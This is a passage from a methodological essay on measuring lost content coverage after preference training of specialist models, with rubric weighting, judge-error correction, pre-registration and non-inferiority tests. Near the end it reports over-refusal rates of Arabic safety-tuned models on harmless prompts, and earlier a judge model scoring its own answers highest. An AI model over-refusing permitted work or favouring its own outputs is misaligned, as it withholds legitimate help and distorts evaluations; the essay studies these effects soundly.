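| Take the prescribed folic acid | 2 | missed | missed |
| Take the tablets on the same day each week | 1 | met | met |
| The drug can harm the liver and bone marrow | 1 | met | met |
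| Keep alcohol low | 1 | missed | missed |

The supervised model scores 12/15, or 80%, and the preference-trained model scores 10/15, or 67%. Without weights, the scores would be 6/8 and 5/8, or 75% and 62.5%. The weighted loss of 13.3 points is close to the unweighted loss of 12.5 only because the lost item has a mid-range weight. If the preference-trained model had dropped the weekly schedule instead of contraception, the weighted loss would have been 20 points. If it had dropped the reason for the blood tests, the weighted loss would have been under 7 points. The unweighted loss is 12.5 points in every case.

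A developer would average these scores over all the prompts, and the gap between the two averages is the preference-training tax.

Weights are judgements and can be unreliable. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same details without guidance, the models' agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written guide to what makes a detail critical, agreement rose to 0.66, although the pair of models and the set of details also changed. Clinicians who used the guide matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. It seems sensible to report the unweighted score as well, so that readers can see whether the weights change the conclusion.

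Splitting a point into several items can also increase its total weight. If the pharmacists split the warning signs into three items and gave each a weight of 3, the warning signs would count for 9. Chen and colleagues limit this effect by sorting checks into three tiers of importance, scoring each tier separately, and combining the scores with fixed weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, so dozens of background checks can't outweigh a few critical ones.

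### Items for errors

An answer can contain every required point and still include an error, such as telling a patient to take a double dose after missing one. Rubrics can include items that lower the score for such errors. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) uses "avoid" nuggets, which lower the score of any response that contains them. Other rubrics use items with negative weights.

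GAMUT builds the penalty into the score. For each tier, the score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C},$$

where $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ count the checks that the answer meets, partly meets, misses and contradicts. An answer that meets four checks out of six, misses one and contradicts one scores 2/7, or 29%. If it had merely stayed silent on the contradicted check, it would have scored 67%.

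This is reasonable for ranking models by reliability, but it could hide a loss of coverage. Suppose preference training for caution turns that 29% answer into one that meets three checks and misses three. The answer now contains less of the required content, since it met four checks before, but its score rises to 50%. To measure a loss of coverage, a developer should leave the error items out of the coverage formula and report them alongside the coverage score.

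GAMUT scores are low. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7% overall and 63.9% on the critical checks. The weakest models missed about two-thirds of all checks. Chen and colleagues compared finished models with one another, so they didn't measure the effect of any training stage.

### Searching a rubric for gaps

Experts also forget things, so Rubricon looks for missing requirements in several ways. It breaks the prompt into separate requests and checks that the rubric covers each one. It also has a model write a deliberately poor answer and adds items for any faults the rubric misses. The most useful check for coverage is probably what Tkachenko and colleagues call completeness probing. A model tries to write an answer that satisfies every item in the current rubric. A second model, which sees only the question and that answer, lists what a high-quality answer would still need. A final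 step turns the real omissions into new items. If the pharmacists had forgotten folic acid, an answer could satisfy their whole list without mentioning it, and the second model might notice the omission.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the method by scoring answers from eight models with both the generated rubrics and expert-written ones, then comparing the rankings. They used four benchmarks, including HealthBench, a collection of health conversations from OpenAI (2025) with rubrics that physicians wrote and weighted by importance. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.364 for the initial rubrics. It rose to 0.395 after all the additions, 0.408 after the removal of bad items, and 0.428 after a second round. On HealthBench, the final correlation was 0.388. The searches helped, but the generated rubrics still ranked answers quite differently from the experts'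 rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

An example from Tkachenko and colleagues shows how demanding the physicians' criteria are. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is turning pale, and asks whether over-the-counter medicine will do. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both replied that this was an emergency, told the user to call an ambulance, and mentioned an adrenaline injector, but they scored only 0.208 and 0.338 under the physicians' rubric. In the study's subset of 1,704 HealthBench prompts, the physicians' rubrics averaged 14.7 criteria each. The benchmark's human-written responses did not score highly under these rubrics either, which is another reason not to treat a reference answer as a list of required points.

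Rubricon is designed to tell strong answers from weak ones, so it avoids basic items that any existing model would pass. A test for lost content should keep those items, because preference training could remove content that the supervised specialist always includes. If the pharmacists dropped the weekly schedule from their rubric because the supervised model always includes it, they could not detect its loss after preference training.

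### Keeping coverage apart from quality

Han and colleagues label 66 of the 101 items in DEER's rubric as coverage and 35 as quality. Coverage items measure whether a required component is present wherever the report needs it, and quality items measure how well the writer handled the content that is present. A judge scores each item from 1 to 10.

The items are the same for all 50 tasks, so they have to be general. For example, one criterion is whether the report specifies its scope and limitations. For each task, an expert writes a separate document listing the specific content an adequate report must cover, as statements that a judge can check. A second expert in the same field reviews the list.

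Han and colleagues tested how much each part of this contributed. Experts rated 45 reports, with two experts per report, and five language models then judged the same reports with more and more help.

| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions added | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Detailed rubric items added | 0.64 | 0.33 |
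| Expert list for the task added | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The correlation is Pearson's $r$, which was 0.81 between two human experts. Agreement among the judges is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Splitting general criteria into many small items helped very little. The gain came from giving the judges the specific content that the report should contain. With a criterion such as "covers the important safety information", the judge still has to supply the pharmacology, even if the criterion is split into smaller items.

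The systems that Han and colleagues tested did fairly well on structure and style but poorly on fulfilling the request. OpenAI's research agent, for example, scored 7.51 out of 10 for format and style and 4.79 for fulfilling the request. But DEER calculates these figures by averaging the coverage and quality scores within each criterion. Anyone using it to compare two versions of a specialist model would have to keep the coverage and quality scores separate, because better prose could otherwise offset missing content in the average.

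### How judge error changes the measured loss

Before relying on a judge, the developer should have experts mark a sample of the same answers against the same items. Tkachenko and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with experts on more than 3,400 such decisions and found a kappa of 0.58, which is moderate agreement. Non-experts agreed with the experts less than the model did. On 367 of the items, their kappa with the experts was 0.28, compared with 0.46 for the model. Running the judge repeatedly can't replace this check, because GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97% of items across eight runs, so many of its disagreements with the experts must be consistent.

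The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. Let $\theta$ be the true share of required points that are present, $q_1$ the share of present points that the judge recognises, and $q_0$ the share of absent points that it correctly marks as absent. The judge will then report a share

$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0),$$

as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Suppose the judge recognises 85% of the points that are present and 90% of the points that are absent, for both versions of the model. Each extra point of true coverage then adds only $0.85 - 0.10 = 0.75$ points to the judged figure. True coverage of 80% appears as 70%, and true coverage of 76% appears as 67%, so a loss of 4 points looks like a loss of 3. (The same holds for weighted coverage if the judge errs equally often on heavy and light items.) A judge like this shrinks a loss but can't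 create one or reverse its direction.

If the developer knows the two rates, the shrinkage can be undone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the equation for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

This correction turns 70% back into 80% and 67% back into 76%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it works badly with a weak judge because the denominator becomes small. If a judge is right 55% of the time on both present and absent points, the denominator is 0.1, so each percentage point of noise in $p$ becomes ten percentage points in the corrected figure.

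Errors that differ between the two versions are much worse. A warm answer might work the weekly schedule into a sentence about finding a routine, where the judge overlooks it. Or the judge might credit a confident, friendly answer with a point that it only half makes. In the table below, only the judge's ability to recognise points in the preference-trained model's answers changes, and it treats the supervised model's answers as before.

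| Points recognised in preference-trained answers | True coverage | Judged coverage | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, as for the supervised model | 80% → 76% | 70% → 67% | 3 points |
| 89% | 80% → 76% | 70% → 70% | none |
| 80% | 80% → 80% | 70% → 66% | 4 points |

A difference of four or five points in the judge's hit rate is enough to hide a real loss of coverage or make one appear where there is none. Adding prompts would not fix this, because the error doesn't average out, and it would make the wrong result look more certain.

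Judges can disagree about a model's score and still largely agree on how far it leads another model. Tkachenko and colleagues trained two versions of one small model with different rubrics and had three judges score the same HealthBench answers. The better version scored 0.74, 0.68 or 0.57 depending on the judge, but its lead over the other version stayed between 0.027 and 0.035.

Two of GAMUT's judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked all 14 models identically. A third, Qwen3-VL 235B, gave scores 4 to 11 points higher, depending on which model's answers it was marking, with the largest increase for its own. GPT-4o led Qwen3-VL 235B by 1.2 points when Gemini judged, but trailed it by 5.2 when Qwen did. Chen and colleagues regard such swaps between closely ranked models as minor, which is fair for a ranking of 14 models with scores from 5% to 59%. But when comparing two versions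 of one specialist, whose scores should be close, a 6-point swing could decide the result.

The safest course is to measure the judge's error rates separately on each version's answers, with experts who don't know which version wrote each answer. Evaluators often assume instead that error rates measured on one version's answers apply to another's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a language model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same point, measured its judge's error rates on pairs that involved AI reviews and applied the resulting correction to pairs of human reviews as well. It calls the assumption that the rates are the same for both plausible but untested.

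Measuring the judge's hit rate separately for each version takes a lot of expert time. The judge recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs, or 87%, with an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way. To estimate the difference between two hit rates near 85% to within 4 percentage points, a developer would need roughly 600 rubric points that are present in each version's answers, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

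### How well judges notice omissions

Language models are poor at noticing what is missing from a text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with pieces removed, and asked what was missing. A simple program could solve the task, but the models often failed. Fox and colleagues report that models in that benchmark found inserted text almost perfectly in some domains, and that their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. This is probably because transformers, the kind of network behind these models, work by attending to pieces of text, and an omission leaves no text to attend to.

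Fox and colleagues then tested whether the same weakness affects judges of clinical notes. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a flawed copy. The flawed copy lacked the main statement of a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs, and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202. They tried eight judge designs and measured the fraction of pairs in which each gave the flawed copy the lower score. Guessing would give 0.5. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the instructions, taking votes, and optimising the prompt automatically did not make any of them usable. Doctors may not share this weakness, since physicians in an earlier experiment with planted errors, cited by Fox and colleagues, caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

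A judge who gives each of the two methotrexate answers a mark for overall quality could therefore easily miss the loss of the weekly schedule. In the clinical study, it helped to list the facts that the transcript establishes and then check the note for each one, which is how a coverage rubric works. The improvement was partial. One version of this procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes, while another flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones.

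Those rates probably understate how well a judge could do with a good rubric. The procedures had to compile their own lists of facts, whereas an expert-written rubric would supply one. Both procedures also failed when the note repeated the deleted fact elsewhere, and a coverage rubric would rightly count such a fact as present. But the list alone accounted for only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact, so a developer who gives the judge a complete rubric but asks for one overall mark would lose most of the benefit.

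## Registering the test in advance and setting the loss against the gain

Even with a complete rubric and a separate verdict on each point, a developer can change the result by making choices after seeing it. In the methotrexate table, coverage fell from 80% to 67% because the preference-trained model dropped the advice on contraception. Suppose the developer then decides that this item never belonged in the rubric, since many patients with rheumatoid arthritis are past childbearing age. Without it, both models score 10 out of 13 and the loss disappears. The argument isn't absurd, and the developer may sincerely believe it, but would probably never have thought of it if the supervised model had been the one to omit contraception.

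Pre-registration guards against this by having the developer fix and date the hypotheses, rubric, scoring and analysis before seeing any results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices that researchers can adjust to get the result they want, and the table below adapts that list to a test of coverage.

| What to fix | What to write down | Bias if the developer chooses it afterwards |
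|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full list, and how the developer drew it | Cherry-picking: questions that went badly drop out as "unrepresentative" |
| Rubric items and weights | Every item, its weight, and whether it is critical | Outcome switching: whatever the model lost becomes optional |
| Judge and its instructions | The exact model version or panel, the full instructions, a rule for disagreements | Judge shopping: the developer keeps the judge that finds the smallest loss |
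| Decoding settings | Temperature (how random the choice of tokens is), length limit, answers per prompt | Tuning to the result: the settings happen to suit the version the developer prefers |
| Model versions | The saved copies to compare, and the number of training runs | Best-of-many selection: the luckiest run stands for all of them |
| Exclusions | What happens to refusals, blank answers and answers that hit the length limit | Selective exclusion: answers with missing content leave the data as "technical failures" |
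| Margin | The largest loss to treat as unimportant, in points, with a reason | Moving the goalposts: the margin grows until the loss fits inside it |
| Decision rule | The main comparison, the test, and the action that follows each result | Hindsight: the most flattering comparison becomes the one intended all along |

Such choices can matter more than the training under test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored the same model's answers to school mathematics problems using two rules for extracting the final answer. Accuracy on the same set of answers was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other. Vaccaro shows how choices multiply in an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Nine models, three system prompts, two ways of handling outliers and a few other defensible variations gave 2,430 versions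 of the experiment. Some versions produced stronger anchoring than people usually show, some produced none, and some produced the reverse.

Running many comparisons also makes a false alarm more likely. If preference training changed nothing and a developer ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends naming in advance which comparisons count as tests, labelling everything else exploratory, and disclosing any prompts that the researchers tried and abandoned.

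It is easiest to register a test of preference training before that training starts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers who use commercial models register an experiment for a model that no company has released yet, so that nobody can have seen its answers. The developer of a specialist model could pilot the rubric and the judge's instructions on the supervised version's answers to a separate set of prompts, register the plan, and only then train on preferences.

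### Recording later changes

A plan may need changes once work begins. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows a good way to record them. The study tests whether open models act against their own moral judgment, so it measures conduct and not coverage. In one scenario, a hospital employee could save three jobs by understating how long emergency patients wait. Reblitz-Richardson registered the main plan before any scenario existed, then logged 17 amendments, each with a date and a note of whether any data existed yet.

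| When the amendment was made | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before any model data existed | 11 | Treat neutral options, such as asking for an extension, as not breaking the rule |
| After some data existed, but before the analysis it governs | 4 | Add a second measure based on the probability of each option |
| After seeing the relevant data | 2 | Change the rule for when a model's judgment counts as stable, and report the result under both rules |

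In a separate log for another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson required 80% agreement between two ways of reading the model's choices. The model failed twice, reaching 68.8% and then 76.6% in a better-matched check. Reblitz-Richardson then calculated that random sampling would have limited even a perfect measurement to about 74% agreement in a check of this kind, and lowered the pass mark to 66.8%, which the model met. The calculation seems sensible, but readers might reasonably distrust a change made after the failure. The paper reports both the failure under the original mark and the pass under the new one, so readers can decide which to accept.

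The pharmacists could handle the contraception item the same way. If they came to doubt it after seeing the results, they would report a loss of 13 points with the item and no loss without it, and say that they began to doubt it only after seeing the results.

A log also needs dates that other people can trust. The commit dates on Yuan's pre-registration for the financial-filings study, for example, come from a private repository, and Yuan acknowledges that nobody timestamped them independently. A public registry would provide an independent timestamp.

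### Arguments for and against pre-registration

*Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed pre-registering research on language processing. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, in which the sceptic makes most of the strong points. The sceptic argues that much useful research starts from curiosity about a model, not from a hypothesis. If registration became a mark of quality, supervisors would steer students towards safe, predictable questions. Researchers who had publicly predicted a result might also try harder to get it, so registration could encourage the manipulation it is meant to prevent. And because registering an idea takes less work than testing it, people could claim ideas without testing them and discourage others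 from pursuing them.

Søgaard and colleagues add that stricter checks remove true findings along with false ones. They think most mistakes in the field do little harm, because other researchers can quickly rerun the work. They would therefore require registration only where errors could do serious harm, and they name legal and medical decision support as high-risk areas.

Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate economic behaviour, asked what registration could add when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro, who wants registration to become standard for behavioural experiments on AI agents, replies that the low cost makes it necessary, because researchers can try one version after another until something works. Publishing the code doesn't fix this, because it reveals only the version they kept. Researchers could still explore first and register afterwards,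 so Vaccaro's template asks how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They could lie about that, though a public record makes lying riskier.

For a clinical specialist model, the two sides nearly agree, because the test has one main question, the developer wants a particular answer, and a false report of "no loss" could harm patients. The sceptic's objections apply better to research on why content disappears. A researcher studying whether squeezing or likelihood displacement is responsible should probably explore freely first, then register a confirmatory test.

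### Comparing three versions

In the basic design, the general, supervised and preference-trained versions of the model answer the same prompts with the same decoding settings. The developer can find the preference-training tax by comparing the last two, and can include the general version to see what the whole process achieved. It can also help to test the supervised version with a written instruction to be warmer, since a prompt alone might produce the targeted behaviour.

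Every version answers every prompt, so the developer can subtract one version's score from another's on each prompt. This removes much of the variation in scores caused by some prompts being hard for all versions.

The developer should hide from the judge which version wrote each answer by removing the labels and shuffling the answers. A very warm tone may still reveal the version, which is another reason to measure the judge's errors separately for each version.

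The developer should repeat the preference training several times from the same supervised copy, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. Suppose five runs lose 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 points of coverage. The average loss is 4 points, but a developer who trained only once could have reported a loss as low as 1 or as high as 8. Singh found a similar problem when comparing two methods of compressing a model. Both methods require a small sample of text for setup, and drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons.

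The developer should also record the length of every answer. If answers shrink from 180 words to 140 as coverage falls, the model may have learned to be brief from the preference pairs. But the developer shouldn't divide coverage by length, because a patient who isn't told about the weekly schedule still lacks that information, however short the answer is.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show preservation

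A conventional significance test checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with the assumption of no difference. A non-significant result can mean that the difference is tiny or that the test was too small to detect it. Suppose coverage falls by an average of 4 points over 30 prompts, and the change has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 3.5, so the result is not significant. A developer who treated that result as evidence that coverage was preserved would have an incentive to run the smallest test possible.

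A non-inferiority test assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin and requires the data to rule that out. An equivalence test also requires the data to rule out a gain that large. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) states that equivalence "must be demonstrated."

The calculation for both tests uses the same interval. If $\bar d$ is the average change in coverage per prompt, $s$ the standard deviation of those changes and $n$ the number of prompts, the 90% interval is

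$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t$ is about 1.66 for 120 prompts. With a margin of $m$ points, the developer has shown non-inferiority if the lower end is above $-m$, and equivalence if the whole interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each end corresponds to a one-sided test with a 5% error rate. Non-inferiority is usually enough for coverage, since the developer wants to rule out a loss and wouldn't object to a gain.

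Whether a loss is detectable and whether it is small enough to ignore are separate questions, so with a margin of 5 points several outcomes are possible:

| 90% interval for the change in coverage | Loss detected? | Loss of 5 points ruled out? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 to +1.5 | No | Yes | Coverage held, within the margin |
| −3.8 to −0.6 | Yes | Yes | A real but small loss |
| −7.0 to −1.0 | Yes | No | A real loss, possibly larger than the margin |
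| −10.2 to +2.2 | No | No | Too little data to say |
| −12.0 to −6.0 | Yes | No | A loss larger than the margin |

A real difference can be small enough to fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, used a margin of 10 points and found that 12 models performed equivalently in the two languages. Conventional tests still detected a difference between the languages for four of those models, but it was never larger than 4.8 points.

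Few developers run such tests. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, taken from research papers and from model and software documentation. None of the claims came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with published item-by-item results for the tasks in question.

### Choosing the margin

Some researchers base the margin on the spread of the scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses a fraction of the variation among human annotators, such as half. These rules are easy to apply and hard to manipulate. But they give a larger margin when the measurement is noisier, and noise is a poor reason to accept a bigger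 loss of medical advice.

It would probably be better to work out what a given loss could mean for patients. The weekly schedule is worth 20 points in the methotrexate rubric, so a 5-point margin would allow the model to drop the schedule from a quarter of its answers if it lost nothing else. Pharmacists who saw this would surely want a smaller margin or a separate rule for the schedule.

If the developer sets no margin in advance, the data can still rule out losses above some size. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed, but calls these figures "exclusion bounds" and warns against reading them as declarations of equivalence. Almost any result passes a margin that is wide enough, so passing one chosen afterwards does not establish equivalence.

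### An example with 120 prompts

Suppose a developer has a clinical specialist model answer 120 prompts at each stage and gets the following scores. All the numbers are invented, and both scales run from 0 to 100.

| Version | Content coverage | Targeted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| General | 70 | 40 |
| Supervised | 78 | 45 |
| Preference-trained | 74 | 72 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 8 points of coverage, and preference training then took away 4 of them while adding 27 points of behaviour. The loss does not show when the final model is compared only with the general model, because the net change is a gain of 4 points of coverage and 32 points of behaviour.

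If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is $20/\sqrt{120} \approx 1.83$ points, and the 90% interval for the change is about −7.0 to −1.0. Both this interval and the 95% interval, −7.6 to −0.4, exclude zero, so the developer has detected a loss. But the 90% interval extends past −5, so the developer has not shown that the loss is within a 5-point margin, even though the measured loss is 4 points. The developer can claim only that the data rule out a loss much above 7 points.

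If the two versions had answered different sets of 120 prompts instead of being paired on the same set, and each version's scores also had a standard deviation of 20, the interval would have been about −8.3 to +0.3 and the developer would have missed the loss.

The interval describes uncertainty about prompts, but the developer also needs an interval for training runs. If the 4-point loss is the average of the five runs that lost 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 points, the 90% interval across runs is about −6.8 to −1.2, which also extends past −5. Yuan's plan for the financial-filings study required both kinds of interval to fall within a 5-point margin, and at least seven of the eight runs to do so individually.

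Sampling more answers per prompt does not replace adding more prompts. If the developer drew four answers per prompt from each of the five runs, the preference-trained model would produce 2,400 answers. Treating them as 2,400 independent prompts with the same spread would shrink the interval to between −4.7 and −3.3, and the loss would wrongly appear to be within the margin of 5. *A validity-guided workflow* therefore recommends planning the sample size around independent units. Dependence can also be less obvious, as in *Principled Under Pressure*, where sampled answers to different scenarios shared one stream of random numbers and three verdicts changed once Reblitz-Richardson allowed for this.

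How many prompts would have been enough depends on the true loss. Singh gives a formula for planning such tests. Extended to a true loss of $\delta$ points, it is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,s}{m - \delta}\right)^2,$$

which gives a non-inferiority test an 80% chance of succeeding. With $s = 20$ and a margin of 5, the developer needs about 100 prompts if the true loss is zero, 275 if it is 2 points, and nearly 2,500 if it is 4. A true loss close to the margin is therefore very hard to certify, and a true loss above it should fail. (Singh also applies the formula to equivalence tests with no true difference. Such a test can fail at either end of the interval, so its chance of success would be only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores it to 80% and raises the 100 prompts to about 140.)

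### Weighing the loss against the gain

None of these tests can show whether a 27-point gain in behaviour justifies a 4-point loss in coverage. The developer also needs a rule for deciding that, and should register it with everything else.

The simplest rule is to set a limit on the loss and choose the version that behaves best among those within the limit. The developer has to specify whether the measured loss must be under the limit or whether the data must rule out any larger loss. With a limit of 5 points, the preference-trained model passes on the measured loss but fails the stricter test. A limit works well when coverage has a clear minimum, but a loss of 4.9 points then doesn't count against a version at all, while a loss of 5.1 rules it out.

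A weighted sum makes the trade-off between coverage and behaviour explicit. If each point of coverage is worth $k$ points of behaviour, the preference-trained model wins when $27 > 4k$, or $k < 6.75$. If the loss is 7 points, the bad end of the interval, that threshold falls to just under 4. Choosing $k$ is difficult because there is no natural way to convert points of warmth into missing safety advice, and rescaling the warmth scores would change the answer. A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain in warmth offset any loss of content.

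Plotting both quantities postpones the question of value and may turn up a better option. Suppose the developer trains two more models, one with a higher $\beta$ and one with a different dataset:

| Version | Content coverage | Targeted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 78 | 45 |
| Preference-trained, higher $\beta$ | 77 | 64 |
| Preference-trained, original | 74 | 72 |
| Preference-trained, different data | 73 | 66 |

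The model trained on different data is worse than the original on both behaviour and coverage, so no sensible rule would choose it. The other three form the frontier, where improving one quantity means losing some of the other. The model with the higher $\beta$ keeps 19 of the 27 points gained in behaviour and loses one point of coverage. With the same spread, its coverage interval is about −4.0 to +2.0, so it would also pass the strict version of the 5-point limit. It would have the highest weighted sum for any $k$ between about 2.7 and 19, a range wide enough that the developer might not need to agree on an exact value.

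If a developer tries 30 models and keeps the one that looks best on a plot, some of its advantage will be due to luck, so the developer should run a confirmatory test of that model on new prompts.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, report results on two axes in this way. They measured how often Arabic-capable models refused harmless prompts, which they should rarely do, and harmful ones, which they should usually do. Each model had supervised training on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, then DPO.

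| Model and version | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 18.6% | 92.4% |
| Qwen 7B, after DPO | 13.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 8B, supervised | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 8B, after DPO | 31.3% | 96.2% |

After DPO, Qwen refused fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless, while Llama refused more of both. A developer who tracked only refusals of harmful prompts would have called DPO a failure for Qwen and a success for Llama. As an example of a selection rule, Zbib and colleagues consider only versions that refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, then choose the one that refuses the fewest harmless prompts. Under that rule, the supervised version beats the DPO version for both models. With a minimum of 85%, Qwen's DPO version would win, and with 95%, only Llama's DPO version would qualify. They say that whoever deploys the model should set the target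 based on their own costs before selecting a version.

They also show how unreliable the result of a single training run can be. Two Llama runs that differed in the labelled order of their training files produced models that refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts. The training software may have reshuffled the files, so the order might not be the cause, but either run alone would have given a misleading picture of DPO.

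In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether a model can learn something narrow without changing elsewhere. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine. To compare training methods, they plotted how well the model learned the medical task against how well it behaved on other questions. Where they could, they varied the strength of each method, which produced a curve instead of a single point. Giving extra weight to about 300 examples of good behaviour protected the model's general conduct but weakened its performance on the task. A KL penalty and DPO, both applied to protect good behaviour, gave the best trade-offs. In a second experiment, a small model learned arithmetic but also became too agreeable. The intervals over six training runs were so wide that they urge caution in ranking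 the methods.

The Arabic study counted refusals, and *Selective Generalization* measured "task performance" by how often the model gave harmful medical advice, so neither study measured content coverage. A developer could use the same kind of plot for a specialist model, with coverage on one axis and warmth on the other.

### A separate limit for critical omissions

All three rules use average coverage, and an average can hide which points disappeared. In the methotrexate rubric, a 4-point loss could mean that 60% of answers no longer mention that the drug can harm the liver and bone marrow (weight 1). It could also mean that 20% of answers no longer say to take the tablets weekly, a far more dangerous omission.

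Gains elsewhere can completely hide a loss in an average score. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases taken from public results. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 cases, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A specialist could likewise mention alcohol more often and the weekly schedule less often, and keep the same average.

A developer should therefore list the critical items in advance and set a limit on how often answers may omit each one. No gain in warmth or other content should excuse exceeding a limit. The limits should apply both to the final model's omission rate and to the change from the supervised version, because an omission endangers the patient equally whichever stage of training caused it.

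It takes many answers to show that an omission is rare. If none of 120 answers to methotrexate questions omits the weekly schedule, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 2.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 answers without an omission, and they should come from different prompts. An ordinary sample of 120 prompts would include few about methotrexate, so the developer would need a separate set of prompts for the critical items. Experts should read every answer that the judge marks as missing a critical item. They should also read a sample of the answers it passes, because a judge that wrongly credits 10% of absent points would miss one dangerous answer in ten.

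## Pre-registered experiments on specialist models

No known study pre-registers a coverage rubric for free text and then compares the supervised and preference-trained versions of one specialist model, though one may exist. The closest pre-registered experiment on a specialist model is Yuan's study of financial filings, which tested short exact answers instead of prose. A few other studies measured something closer to content coverage, but they either pre-registered less or changed something other than preference training.

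### Studies that come close

In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) counted the objects that image descriptions leave out. Lee compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general model that answers questions about pictures, with four versions that other researchers had preference-trained to stop it from mentioning objects that aren't there. Lee had all five models describe the same 500 photographs in detail.

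| Model | Objects present that it named | Object mentions that were wrong | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.5% | 14.4% | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 3.4% | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 3.9% | 78 |
| CSR | 66.0% | 5.5% | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 12.1% | 84 |

All four models made fewer mistakes but also left out more of what was in the picture. RLAIF-V did so even though its descriptions were slightly longer. Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write longer descriptions by lowering the score of the token that ends an answer. This recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost coverage, because nearly all the extra mentions repeated objects the models had already named. Much of the improvement also came from saying less. When Lee made the starting model stop early, so that it named as few objects as each of these three models, this alone reproduced 58 to 86% of their reduction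 in wrong mentions across two sets of photographs.

Lee set some rules in advance for a method of restoring the missing objects, but not for the test for a loss. Lee also left out a fifth preference-trained model because its share of objects named did not fall, so the loss appeared in four of the five models.

In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to summarise hospital stays with fewer claims that contradict the patient's records. A model could do this simply by making fewer claims, so to limit the loss of content, they kept a preference pair only if its two summaries differed by at most six checkable claims. Before a final test on 1,000 patients from another collection, they fixed the patients, prompts, random seeds and analysis. Contradicted claims became rarer, and the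 number of checkable claims hardly changed.

But a summary can omit that a blood thinner was stopped, add a normal potassium result, and still have the same number of claims. A coverage rubric would catch the omission. Liu and colleagues also excluded any saved copy whose summaries averaged more than half a claim fewer than the original model's on their development prompts, so the steady claim count is partly a result of selection. Their DPO run started from the general model rather than their supervised version, so the comparison does not isolate a loss caused by preference training.

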